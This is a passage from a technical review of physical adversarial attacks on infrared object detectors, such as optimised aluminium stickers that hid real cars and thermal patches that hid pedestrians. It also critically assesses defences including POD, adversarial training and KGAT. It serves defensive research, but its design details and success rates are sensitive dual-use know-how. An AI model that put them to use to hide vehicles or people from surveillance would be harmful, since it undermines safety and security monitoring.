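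The detector missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames, an attack success rate of 92.8%. In the example images, it still detects a second vehicle that has no patch. Wei and colleagues give no result for a plain or randomly shaped patch on a vehicle, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from the patch's shape.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the vehicle was a model car, and the attack worked only from a limited range of angles. Their own tests show that results on model cars need caution, because a detector evidently misses a model much more easily than a real car, with or without an attack. With nothing on either car, Faster R-CNN missed a 1:24 scale model in 19.08% of views and the real car in 0.66%. Random shapes hid the model in 35.37% of views and the real car in 6.21%.

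Insulation is also less suited to a car than to a person, because little heat flows out through a car's roof. In sunshine, the outside of an insulating patch may even become hotter than the metal around it.

### Stickers on two real cars

Zhu and colleagues, whose group also developed the bulb board and the aerogel clothing, describe their car-sticker study as the first infrared attack on real cars. They photographed a Mercedes-Benz A200L with a thermal camera while its engine was running, then fitted the photographs onto a three-dimensional mesh of the car so that the model showed its actual warm and cool areas from every direction.

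A program rendered this model from many angles and distances and adjusted the shapes of five aluminium stickers to lower Faster R-CNN's confidence that an object was present. Each sticker has a single grey level, so only its outline and position matter. The program adjusted a three-dimensional blob for each sticker and used the blob's shadow as the outline. The group hoped this would lead to better solutions than changing the outline directly. The program also smoothed the shapes and added random errors in outline, position and brightness, so the stickers would still work if someone cut or placed them slightly wrong.

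The group first tested the stickers on rendered images, from one to eight metres away, all the way round the car and from ground level to directly overhead. Only Faster R-CNN had been part of the design. The table gives the ASR for it and four of the six other detectors:

| Detector | No stickers | Random shapes | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 73.35% |
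| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 95.80% |
| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 86.52% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 83.83% |

As in the coat study, the ASR includes targets the detector would miss anyway. YOLOv3 missed a quarter of the cars without stickers, so its 86.52% ASR overstates the stickers' effect. The stickers still worked well against detectors that the designers had not used, including Deformable DETR, which is a transformer. The three-dimensional coat, also a large pattern, had fooled a transformer too, but this time the search did not include one.

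Zhu and colleagues also applied the older insulating-patch method to the same car model. It hid the car from Faster R-CNN in 14.97% of views, fewer than random shapes did. They attribute this to the constraints that keep each patch in one piece, which leave the optimiser fewer shapes to choose from. The method also designs a separate patch for each image, so it is poorly suited to a test that covers every viewing direction.

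For the physical test, the group used two real A200Ls, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They recorded 30 videos in car parks above and below ground and took 3,688 images from them. Faster R-CNN, with a confidence threshold of 0.6, gave these rates:

| On the car | ASR, engine running | ASR, engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised stickers | 91.49% | 88.42% |
| Random shapes | 6.21% | 5.72% |
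| Nothing | 0.66% | 1.86% |

Random shapes had about 7% of the effect of the optimised ones, compared with 30% to 44% for the best control in the tests on people. Covering part of a real car therefore does very little against this detector unless the shapes are optimised. A car is large and has many distinctive parts, so a few random stickers may leave enough for the detector to recognise. The result depends on the model, though, since random shapes hid half the rendered cars from YOLOv3.

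The stickers hid the car slightly better when the engine was running. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pattern was less clear on a cold car, which agrees with the equation above. The underground recordings also show that the stickers can work without a cold sky. Concrete that is cooler than the car should be enough. But the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two car parks, so the combined rate could hide a weaker effect underground.

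The camera stood one to two metres above the ground, so the real-car trials did not include overhead views. The evidence for overhead views comes from the rendered images and the 1:24 model, which the group heated with hot water and filmed on a turntable. Optimised stickers hid the model in 84.86% of views. All the cars in the study were the same type, and nobody knows how well the stickers would work on a car of a different shape.

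### Patterns made by sunlight or by mixing materials

In 2025 Long and colleagues used printed colours to make a heat pattern. Dark areas of a printed board absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a board on a car's roof develops warm and cool regions. The group photographed printed colours with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, trained a small network to predict each colour's thermal grey level, and used the predictions to optimise a pattern that works on both kinds of camera.

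On thermal images of vehicles taken from drones, the pattern had an attack success rate of 73.8% against YOLOv5 and 67.4% against YOLOv8. Without the network's predictions, the rates dropped to 20.7% and 23.3%. Single-colour boards hid between 4.6% and 10.9% of vehicles, compared with 75.6% for the optimised board in the same comparison, which also suggests that plain covers do little to hide a vehicle.

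Long and colleagues say that the thermal pattern appears in both sunny and cloudy weather. After dark, G is zero, and the pattern should disappear as the board cools. Their digital tests include LLVIP, a collection of night scenes, where they report rates of 63.0% to 73.2% for the combined attack. But a program added the heat pattern to those images, and sunlight could not have produced it at night, so the results don't show whether the attack would work after dark.

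Huang and colleagues make patches from metals and high-emissivity materials such as ceramic and rubber, with emissivities ranging from 0.04 for aluminium foil to about 0.9 for rubber. Dark-coated aluminium and dark ceramic can look alike to the eye but very different to a thermal camera. In simulation, the patches had an infrared attack success rate (ASR) of 76.8% against YOLOv5 and 78.4% against YOLOv11. The attack had little effect when the patches covered 10% of the vehicle, but its ASR exceeded 70% when they covered 30%.

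The group also simulated snow, desert and a city at night. Across five detectors, the attack success rate in these scenes was between 53.5% and 59.0%, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches. The group ran no physical trials. The simulation leaves out reflection, so its metal parts are far too cold, and real patches would have less contrast than the simulated ones.

### Defences tested on vehicles

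Research on defences is almost entirely about pedestrians. Of the four vehicle attacks described here, only the car stickers have published results against defences on cars, and those results are digital. Zhu and colleagues tried adversarial training and four ways of cleaning up the image: masking pixels, reducing the number of grey levels, JPEG compression, and smoothing by total variation minimisation. The ASR was 96.31% without a defence and between 88.83% and 94.81% with one, so the best defence lowered it by only 7.5 points.

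The weak results from cleaning are unsurprising, because these methods work best on faint, fine-grained noise and a sticker is a large area with one grey level. Wei and colleagues make the same point about smoothing and their insulating patch. For adversarial training, Zhu and colleagues cite an early method that makes faint changes to every pixel. A detector trained on images of cars with stickers might do much better, but they don't report testing this.

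Zhao and colleagues trained detectors on attacked thermal images containing cars, buses and trucks. However, they trained against faint changes to the pixels and averaged the scores over all classes, so protection for vehicles alone is unclear. Their only test with a physical type of patch used pedestrians. Some relevant work may be secret. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition for defence, attributes the shortage of labelled military infrared images to confidentiality.

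Some findings about people should also apply to vehicles. The detectors are largely the same, and both kinds of patterns are coarse shapes with few grey levels, so training on realistic attacked images is reasonable to try. The training set would have to show vehicles from all sides, with hot and cold engines and in sun and shade. Adaptive attacks should also apply to vehicles, since an attacker with a three-dimensional car model can rerun the search on the defended detector.

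A vehicle detector can look robust in a test with random shapes and still fail against a deliberate attack. Faster R-CNN found the real cars in almost 94% of images with random stickers, but in fewer than 9% of images with optimised ones.

Methods that remove a pattern and fill in the gap may also work less well on vehicles than on people. A clothed torso usually has a fairly even temperature, which makes the missing part easier to guess. A missing piece of bonnet could be hot from the engine, warm from the sun or as cold as the street, and a wrong guess could add another false pattern to the image of the car.

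## Does training on random patches protect a detector?

The first defence built for thermal detectors, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), trains the detector to find people without removing the pattern from the image. Strack and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at an IEEE image-processing conference in 2024. The training set uses ordinary thermal images with random squares pasted over them instead of real attacks, and the labels mark both the squares and the people.

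Adversarial training, the usual alternative, takes much more work. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's search, it looks for detector parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\, J\big(f_\theta(A(p,x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search, and the defender has to rerun it again and again as the detector changes. POD in effect replaces the worst patch p with an average over random patches r:

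$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(A(r,x)),\,y_r\big)\Big]$$

where y_r is the original labels plus a label for each pasted square. Drawing a random patch takes almost no time. The catch is that a detector can do well on average over random patches and still fail on one pattern that somebody has searched for.

POD assumes that few such patterns are possible in infrared. Strack and colleagues describe a HotCold Block patch as having nine cells, each either hot or cold. That allows only 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, not counting differences in size and position. If each cell could take any of 256 grey levels, there would be more than 10²¹ arrangements.

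### How POD alters the training images

For each training image, the program draws a random number of patches. It gives each one a random size and place, and fills it in one of three ways:

- **Erased**: every pixel becomes zero, so the patch is plain black, like a uniformly cold object.
- **Inverted**: light and dark change places within the square. A warm torso turns dark and a cool background turns bright, but the soft texture of a thermal image remains.
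- **Noise**: every pixel gets its own random grey value. No arrangement of heaters or insulation could reproduce this. It stands in for attacks with finer texture than today's materials allow.

The squares can land anywhere in the image, so many cover only background. An earlier defence for colour images, Ad-YOLO, always put its training patches at the centre of a person. Strack and colleagues rejected that placement because attackers using HotCold Block or the insulating patches of Wei and colleagues choose where on the body to put them.

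The detector then gets a second class. Besides "person" it must learn "patch", a single label for all three fillings. The program knows where it pasted each square, so the extra labels cost nothing. To keep the new task from crowding out the old one, a weighted cross-entropy loss gives the two classes unequal importance:

$$L_{class} = -\,0.9\; y_{person}\log p_{person} \;-\; 0.1\; y_{patch}\log p_{patch}$$

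Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and p is the probability the detector assigns to each class. At equal probabilities, an error on a person counts nine times as much as an error on a patch.

A detector trained this way can also draw a box around the pattern, which could warn an operator that someone is trying to hide. Strack and colleagues show examples of this for three attacks. But they report scores only for detecting people, so we don't know how often the detector finds a patch or mistakes a rucksack for one.

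### What the training gained

Strack and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,169 FLIR images with 1,810 labelled people, and repeated each experiment five times. They made all the attacks digitally, by pasting patches into stored images.

Two of the four test patches, HotCold Block and the insulating patch with an optimised shape and position, imitate real heat patterns. The insulating patch was tested on 97 images from CVC-14, with a separate patch for each image. The third patch is a square of random noise. The fourth is AdvPatch, which Thys and colleagues devised for colour images. Its detailed texture can't be built from heat materials, so it serves as a digital stress test.

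| Attack | AP, standard training | AP, POD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Random noise patch | 0.644 | 0.808 |
| HotCold Block | 0.362 | 0.764 |
| AdvPatch | 0.207 | 0.790 |
| Shape-optimised patch (CVC-14) | 0.501 | 0.913 |

HotCold Block lowered the standard detector's AP by 56 points and the POD detector's by 17. On the CVC-14 images, both detectors started with an AP of about 0.98, and the shape-optimised patches lowered AP by 48 points without POD and by 7 points with POD. Training with POD took about 25 minutes, compared with 21 for standard training.

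These gains are too large to be due to chance in a small test. AP isn't a simple proportion, but treating it as one gives a rough margin of error of seven points either way for a score of 76% on 154 people. Repeating the training five times doesn't reduce that margin, because all five detectors were tested on the same 154 people.

The safer reading of the results on clean images is that POD does no harm when nobody is attacking. That is useful, since adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. Strack and colleagues present the improvement on clean images as a benefit of POD and suggest that the detector learns more varied cues when parts of the body are missing. But the gain of 1.6 points is well inside the margin, and there was no gain on the clean CVC-14 images.

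Strack and colleagues have released more than one version of the paper, with different figures. The table follows the longer version. In a shorter one, the standard detector scores 0.335 under random noise, about half the 0.644 above, perhaps because the patch sizes or other settings differed. POD has an advantage in both versions, so the direction of the effect is solid, but its size depends on details of the set-up. In the shorter version, standard training scores 0.451 and POD 0.802 under HotCold Block, and 0.606 and 0.811 under the shape-optimised patches.

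### Which parts of POD matter

Strack and colleagues tested what the "patch" class contributes by training a version without it on the same random squares. Its AP under AdvPatch was 0.509, compared with 0.790 for full POD. They conclude that learning to locate patches helps a detector resist strong attacks it was not trained on.

However, the extra class made no such difference against the heat patterns. The detector without it scored 0.935 under the shape-optimised patches, slightly above full POD's 0.913. Both scored 0.80 under HotCold Block in the shorter version of the paper. So the class protects mainly against a patch that nobody can currently build. It may still be worth having for the warning it gives, or in case finer thermal materials appear.

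The kind of filling mattered too. These are the AP scores for POD detectors trained on different sets of squares:

| Training squares | AdvPatch | HotCold Block | Shape-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased only | 0.411 | 0.692 | 0.899 |
| Inverted only | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.924 |
| Noise only | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.926 |
| Inverted and noise | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.918 |
| All three | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.913 |

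Erased squares alone did far worse than the others against AdvPatch, which Strack and colleagues attribute to their lack of texture. They also say that the three fillings work together without conflict, but adding erased squares to inverted squares lowered the HotCold Block score from 0.786 to 0.690, and adding them to noise squares lowered it from 0.729 to 0.669. Some of these gaps are close to the spread between repeats, but all are in the same direction. This is odd, because a plain black square looks more like a cold pack or a piece of insulation than either of the other fillings does. A defender could probably leave out the erased squares without losing any protection.

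Still, training with any of the fillings worked much better than training without patches. Even erased squares alone nearly doubled the standard detector's AP under HotCold Block. Much of the standard detector's weakness seems to have come from a lack of training on partly covered people, since random noise, which no attacker had designed, lowered its AP by 28 points.

The last comparison is with training on optimised patches, which Strack and colleagues call Adv-POD. Starting at the fifth epoch, the program pauses every 15 epochs, optimises a new AdvPatch, adds it to a store, and pastes patches from the store into the training images at random sizes and positions. Training this way took about 105 minutes, five times as long as standard training.

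Training on random patches helped little. In the shorter version of the paper, Adv-POD without the "patch" class scored 0.803 under HotCold Block, the same as POD. Under the shape-optimised patches, it scored slightly higher than POD in both versions (0.935 against 0.913 in the longer one). Adv-POD with the "patch" class did worse, scoring only 0.697 under HotCold Block. Strack and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the detector learned to recognise one kind of patch and little else.

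That seems likely, because one patch every 15 epochs gives only seven in a 100-epoch run. All seven also came from AdvPatch, whose fine textures look nothing like insulation or cold packs. The experiment therefore shows that a few unrealistic patches are a poor substitute for thousands of random ones, but not whether training on optimised heat patterns would beat POD.

### Are infrared patches weaker than people thought?

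Strack and colleagues argue from these results that if a few random squares can undo most of the damage, the best infrared attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. Whether that follows depends on how they made the test patches.

A patch optimised against one detector may do little to another. If the HotCold Block patch was optimised against the standard detector and then pasted into images for the POD detector, the test shows only that POD resists a patch made for a different detector. Showing that the attack itself is weak against POD would require rerunning the optimisation against POD and finding that the resulting patch still fails.

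Strack and colleagues don't say which detector they optimised the patches against. They mention accompanying code, but the paper doesn't link to it.

Two details hint that the patches were reused across detectors rather than made anew for each one. The first is the number of shape-optimised patches. Strack and colleagues describe 97 individual shapes and locations for their 97 images, which sounds like a single set used on every detector. Attacking each detector afresh would have needed a separate set of 97.

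The other hint is that random noise, HotCold Block and AdvPatch all end up between 0.76 and 0.81 on the POD detector, although one of them isn't optimised at all and another severely degraded the standard detector. Strack and colleagues notice this for HotCold Block and conclude that the remaining errors come mostly from covering the body. That may be right, but a patch designed for a different detector would also do no more than hide what it covers, so the result fits either explanation equally well.

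Results from Zhao and colleagues are another reason to be cautious about POD's 91% AP. When they attacked their own adversarially trained YOLOv8 with the same family of shape-optimised patches, its AP was 35.61%. The detectors and images differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but POD is unlikely to be that much better than a method that needs far more computation. More probably, the two attacks differed greatly in strength.

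The lack of physical trials matters for the same reason. Strack and colleagues' argument that digital tests are a worst case applies only if the digital and physical patterns are the same. A digital patch made for another detector is not a worst case for a physical pattern designed against the POD detector.

AP is a further problem because it can stay high even when an attack sharply lowers the detector's confidence. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger attack by searching for the best outline for a single cold patch, allowing any smooth closed curve. They tested it on about 120 pedestrians from LLVIP, chosen because the detector was most confident about them. On YOLOv3, the attack cut confidence by an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but AP fell only from 1.00 to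 0.91 because the boxes were still in the right places and few false boxes scored higher. At any normal confidence threshold, an operator would have missed most of these people.

POD's AP under shape-optimised patches is also 0.91, but this doesn't mean that it misses as many people. AP did reflect the damage on these images, since the standard detector's AP fell to 0.50. Without the share of people POD finds at a fixed threshold, though, we can't tell how many a guard relying on it would miss.

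Yong and colleagues do support part of the original claim. They reran three older shape-based attacks and measured the success rate at every confidence threshold. One, a patch meant to fool colour and thermal cameras together, succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. The insulating patch of Wei and colleagues was also very sensitive to the threshold. These attacks had mostly lowered the detector's confidence only slightly, which was enough to count as a success when the threshold was high.

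Strack and colleagues were therefore partly right about the attacks of 2022 and 2023. Some were weaker than their headline numbers suggested, and training on random squares is enough to weaken them further if the attacker doesn't respond. The attack by Yong and colleagues shows that the weakness came from the search methods, not from infrared itself. It uses one cold shape of uniform brightness, covers about 12% of the person's box on average, and still hides people at low thresholds.

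### Later tests of the idea

No other group seems to have published a test of POD itself. Zhao and colleagues mention it among earlier defences but leave it out of the eight methods they compare with their own. Hu and colleagues test two other defences.

Yong and colleagues ran the closest thing to a re-test on thermal images. They gave a trained YOLOv3 one more epoch of training on people covered with simple cold shapes, such as rectangles, triangles, ellipses and stars. They then optimised their attack afresh against the new detector, and it still worked. When they used optimised outlines in the extra epoch instead, the detector resisted the fresh attack noticeably better.

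This result counts against the idea behind POD, but the experiment differed from POD in ways that probably matter. The detector was trained for one epoch, compared with POD's hundred. All the shapes were uniformly cold, like the erased squares that did worst in POD's own comparison, and the detector had no "patch" class. Longer training with inverted and noise squares might have made the detector more resistant.

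Yong and colleagues also tried the extra training on other detectors, this time with optimised shapes. It helped YOLOv3 and RetinaNet considerably but Faster R-CNN very little. They attribute Faster R-CNN's small gain to its two-stage design, which they think keeps the training signal from passing through the network properly. Strack and colleagues tested POD only on YOLOv5, a one-stage detector, so its gains may not carry over to two-stage models.

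Work on colour photographs shows more clearly what happens when the attacker responds. In *IPG* (incremental patch generation), Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) set out to make adversarial training faster and more varied. The standard way to make a universal patch is to optimise it on all the available images until it stops improving, which took them 49 hours for one patch. Their method draws a small random sample, including each image independently with the same small probability. It optimises the patch on that sample for 200 epochs, saves the result, and continues from there with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, about eleven times as many per hour. They were slightly weaker than the slow patch, hiding 60.0% of objects instead of 66.9%, but their effects on the detector's internal features were more varied.

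That is the sort of variety Adv-POD lacked. Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on a half-and-half mixture of clean images and images with 50 of these patches. Their attack success rate counts every object the detector fails to find, with these results:

| Detector and patches | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the training | 62.1% |
| After it, patches used in the training | 16.2% |
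| After it, patches optimised against the new detector | 58.8% |

The training looks excellent against familiar patches but barely helps against new ones. Lee and colleagues call this a significant improvement in robustness, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 3.3 points. Even the result for familiar patches, in the middle row, may be too good. The trained detector's precision score, averaged over stricter and looser overlap rules, was 0.755 on those images but only 0.468 on clean ones. A detector shouldn't do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Perhaps some of the test images were also in the training set.

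Another test by Lee and colleagues is even more directly relevant to POD, though they treat it as a side issue. They trained a second YOLOv5 with ordinary augmentation meant to prepare it for covered objects, including replacing parts of the image with random noise. Patches optimised against that detector had a success rate of 59.3%, compared with 60.0% for the detector without the augmentation. In colour images, training with random occlusion gave practically no protection from an attacker with access to the trained model.

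Random training could work better on thermal images, because heat patterns are much simpler than colour patches and random patches should cover more of what an attacker can do. POD also adds the "patch" class, which Lee and colleagues didn't use. But the comparison shows why scores on existing patches can't be taken as a measure of protection.

*PBCAT* (2025) goes further than POD by training on small optimised patches combined with faint changes to the whole image, to try to cover attacks that don't look like patches as well. Against one recent attack that uses adversarial textures, it improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences. Such textures are usually printed patterns meant for ordinary cameras, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work against heat patterns.

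Rerunning the attack against a POD detector would take little effort, since the detector trains in under half an hour. Two infrared studies from 2026 did rerun their attacks, but on models trained with optimised patterns. Rerunning the attack raised the success rate from 28.16% to 36.89% against the pedestrian detector of Hu and colleagues, and from 15.33% to 78.00% in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which attacked models that combine infrared images with language.

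## Does adversarial training work better when it uses infrared physics?

Most adversarial training assumes an attacker who, instead of adding a patch, alters every pixel of an image slightly, often by no more than 8 of the 256 grey levels. Nobody can do this with clothing or stickers, because it requires access to the digital image between the camera and the detector. Researchers train against such changes anyway, since they are easy to compute and the training sometimes helps against other attacks.

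Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training (KGAT), which Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026, adapts adversarial training to thermal images by using the fact that some kinds of object usually look warmer than others. In their tests, it helped a lot against faint changes but only a little against a heat pattern.

### Faint changes to every pixel

The defender's problem has the same form as adversarial training with patches, except that a faint change δ replaces the patch:

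$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on it, for example 8 grey levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the maximum. The program computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. The detector then trains on the resulting image.

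A detector's loss J has two parts. The classification loss measures errors in naming objects, and the localisation loss measures errors in placing boxes. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the most harmful changes for one are only partly harmful for the other, so an attack on the sum of the two is a compromise. Their method, MTD, makes two attacked copies of each training image, x_cls and x_loc, each aimed at one of the losses. The detector trains on whichever copy gives the higher total loss:

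$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar{x}\,\in\,\{x_{cls},\,x_{loc}\}} J\big(f_\theta(\bar{x}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

They tested this on colour photographs with SSD, an early one-stage detector. These are the mAP50 scores with a limit of 8 grey levels:

| Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
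| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Keeping the two attacks separate gave better results in every column. But even MTD lowered the detector's clean accuracy by a third, and later methods have mostly tried to reduce that loss.

### How KGAT uses the order of warmth

In the M3FD street scenes, the grey values of cars and people change between a clear day, an overcast day and dusk, but which of the two is brighter mostly stays the same. KGAT therefore uses only the order of the values.

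For each training image, the program averages the grey values inside the labelled regions of each class, counting the background as a class, and ranks the classes from coldest to warmest. Unlike the raw values, this ranking stays the same when the contrast of the whole image is adjusted, and faint attacks barely change it. If an attack changes each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, each class average also changes by at most 8 and the gap between two averages by at most 16, so classes more than 16 levels apart keep their order.

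The program then repeats the calculation using the boxes the detector predicts on the attacked image. If the detector labels a car as a person, or puts a box half on the road, the averages shift and the order may change. To have enough boxes, the program includes candidates with confidence as low as 0.05, taken before the step that merges duplicates.

Spearman's rank correlation ρ measures how well the two orders agree:

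$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where K is the number of classes and d_k is the difference between the true and predicted rank of class k. Suppose an image contains background, people and cars, in that order from coldest to warmest. If the predicted boxes put cars below people, two of the ranks are off by one, the sum is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If the whole order is reversed, two ranks are off by two, the sum is 8, and ρ = −1.

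Ideally the detector would train directly to raise ρ. It can't, because ranks jump from one whole number to the next and give the training algorithm no slope to follow. Zhao and colleagues instead use ρ to decide how much each image counts. The weight is

$$w^{\rho} = 1 - \ln(1+\beta\rho)$$

with β = 0.5, which gives these values for the example:

| Predicted order, coldest first | ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
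| Background, people, cars (correct) | 1 | 0.59 |
| Background, cars, people | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Cars, people, background (reversed) | −1 | 1.69 |

An image with a reversed order thus counts nearly three times as much as one with the correct order.

Not every pair of classes has a reliable order, so a second weight reflects stability. For each pair, the program takes all images that contain both classes and subtracts the share in which one is warmer from the share in which the other is, ignoring the sign. If cars are warmer than people in 90% of images, the pair's stability is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the order is a coin toss, it is 0. The average over all pairs in an image is its stability S, and the second weight is

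$$w^{S} = (0.95 + 0.1\,S)^{1.1}$$

The second weight ranges only from about 0.945 to 1.055, so it matters far less than the first. With S = 0.8, the image with two swapped classes gets a combined weight of 0.78 × 1.03 = 0.80. The final loss is the average of the ordinary detection losses, each multiplied by its image's two weights.

KGAT changes only how the detector is trained. The finished detector has the same structure as before and doesn't check the order of warmth in use.

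The comparison can miss attacks that hide people, which is the purpose of heat patterns. If the detector finds no candidate for a class, the program leaves that class out of both rankings. In an image of people and cars, hiding all the people can therefore leave ρ at 1, which gives the image the lowest possible weight. The detection loss still counts the missing people, but at 0.59 of its usual strength.

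### Results against faint changes

Zhao and colleagues added KGAT to three existing methods: MTD, SALC (selective adversarial learning with constraints) and, for SSD only, RobustDet, a detector design with its own defence. Of the earlier methods, SALC had the best average score on YOLOv8. Their tests use the two attacks that Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, define as searches for the image within the limit that maximises one of the two losses. A combined attack alternates between the losses. All three attacks took ten PGD steps with a limit of 8 levels. These are the mAP50 scores for YOLOv8 on M3FD:

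| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Combined attack | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| MTD | 65.8 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| SALC | 71.2 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| MTD with KGAT | 72.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| SALC with KGAT | 73.9 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 52.4 | 60.7 |

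Adding KGAT to SALC raised the score under the combined attack by 8.6 points and the clean score by 2.7. Methods of this kind often raise one of these scores but lower the other. However, all the adversarially trained detectors handled blur worse than the standard one.

Adding KGAT to SALC produced the largest gain for YOLOv8 on M3FD. Under the same combined attack, DINO gained 6.1 points, Faster R-CNN 5.2 and SSD only 0.8. Two networks designed for infrared images, EFLNet and InfMAE, gained 2.5 and 1.8. YOLOv8 gained 7.7 points on FLIR ADAS and 6.1 on KAIST.

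KGAT adds little training time compared with SALC. One epoch took 325 seconds with KGAT, about 4% more than the 313 seconds with SALC, so 100 epochs of KGAT take roughly nine hours. Ordinary training would be faster than either because it doesn't search for attacks.

KGAT also tolerates imprecise bounding boxes. When Zhao and colleagues randomly shifted and resized the training boxes by 30%, SALC's score under the combined attack fell to 49.3 without KGAT and to 59.3 with it. This makes sense because a slightly misplaced box changes a class's average grey value but rarely its rank.

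### Is the order of warmth responsible for the gain?

A detector that gets the order of warmth wrong has usually misplaced or mislabeled its boxes. KGAT may therefore work mainly by giving more weight to difficult images, in which case another measure of difficulty could work as well. Weighting images by their detection loss alone and repeating KGAT with a shuffled order of warmth would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues report neither control.

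The closest thing to a control is CWAT, an earlier method that weights classes by how many objects of each class an image contains. Under the combined attack, it scored 62.2, compared with 55.9 for MTD and 68.8 for MTD with KGAT. Weights unrelated to heat can therefore produce about half of KGAT's gain.

The KAIST results suggest that KGAT can help without a detailed ranking of classes by warmth. KAIST has essentially one labelled class, pedestrians, so there are only people and background to rank. This means ρ can only be 1 or −1, and the stability weight is the same for every image with a person in it. Adding KGAT to MTD still raised YOLOv8's score under the combined attack by 10.6 points, compared with 12.9 on M3FD. Zhao and colleagues take the smaller gain on KAIST as a sign that more classes give the method more to learn from. That may be true, but the gain on KAIST, where people and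 background were the only things to compare, was still about four-fifths of the gain on M3FD.

The best evidence that physics plays a role comes from breaking down the M3FD results by class pair. KGAT clearly improved robustness on images containing pairs with a stable order, but only slightly on images containing unstable pairs. A method that merely picked out difficult images would have no obvious reason to produce this difference. However, the pairs also differ in other ways, such as object size, which could explain some of the pattern.

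The stability weight may not do much. The first weight alone raised SALC's score under the combined attack from 61.3 to 68.1, and the stability weight added another 1.8 points. Clean scores vary by more than that as the stability weight's exponent changes: 72.0 at 0, which switches the weight off, 69.5 at 0.7, and 72.6 at 0.9. A very mild weight shouldn't be worse than both no weight and a slightly stronger one, so differences of two or three points are probably chance. The overall gain of 8.6 points from both weights is much larger.

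### What the theorem establishes

Zhao and colleagues support the method with a theorem comparing two copies of a detector after one training update, one with the ordinary loss and the other with the loss weighted by ρ. According to the theorem, the copy updated with the weighted loss has a lower expected error in the order of warmth, measured as 1 − ρ.

The proof starts from the fact that loose boxes include background. It models the grey value that the predicted boxes give for class i as

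$$G_i = \mu_0 + E_i\,(\mu_i - \mu_0)$$

where μ_i is the true average for the class and μ_0 the average for the whole image. E_i measures how well the detector handles the class: it is the average probability assigned to the correct class times the average share of the box that the object fills. For example, let the image average be 100, people 200 and cars 160. If E is 0.4 for people and 0.8 for cars, the boxes give 140 for people and 148 for cars, and the order comes out wrong. Better detection of people, relative to cars, would put it right.

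The proof works only if the weighted update improves E for the warmer of two classes relative to the cooler one. Zhao and colleagues assume that it does, arguing that weighted training makes predictions more consistent with the objects' real warmth, but that claim is very nearly what the theorem is meant to show.

Even with this assumption, the next step fails for classes colder than the background. Suppose the image average is 100 and two classes have true averages of 80 and 60. Better boxes for the first class lower its measured value from near 100 towards 80. This brings it closer to the second class, so the order of the two becomes less certain. One inequality near the end of the proof is also reversed. This is probably a slip, since the opposite inequality is true and is the one the argument needs.

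Getting the order of warmth right does not necessarily help a detector find more people when it is under attack. The theorem explains the idea behind the weights, but the case for KGAT depends on the experiments.

### How strong were the attacks?

The strength of a PGD attack with ten steps and a limit of 8 depends on the size of each step, which Zhao and colleagues don't give. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, showed how much step size matters. Earlier studies had tested their detectors with steps as large as the limit. Li and colleagues reran the tests on colour photographs with 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit.

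RobustDet, the detector from Dong and colleagues, had a reported AP of 41.5 under the classification attack. When the attack used smaller steps, RobustDet's AP was 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. Part of its network was supposed to tell attacked images from clean ones, but that part worked only when the changes were large and missed a series of small ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested RobustDet on M3FD, where it scored 35.8 under the classification attack. They say they followed Dong and colleagues' set-up for this attack, so they may also have used the large steps. Results for Faster R-CNN trained with MTD show a similar pattern. Its clean score was about 60 in both studies, but the classification attack lowered it to 53.8 in the thermal tests and to 18.2 in Li and colleagues' tests. Without any defence, Faster R-CNN scored 15.6 under the attack in the thermal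 tests and 0.1 in Li and colleagues' tests.

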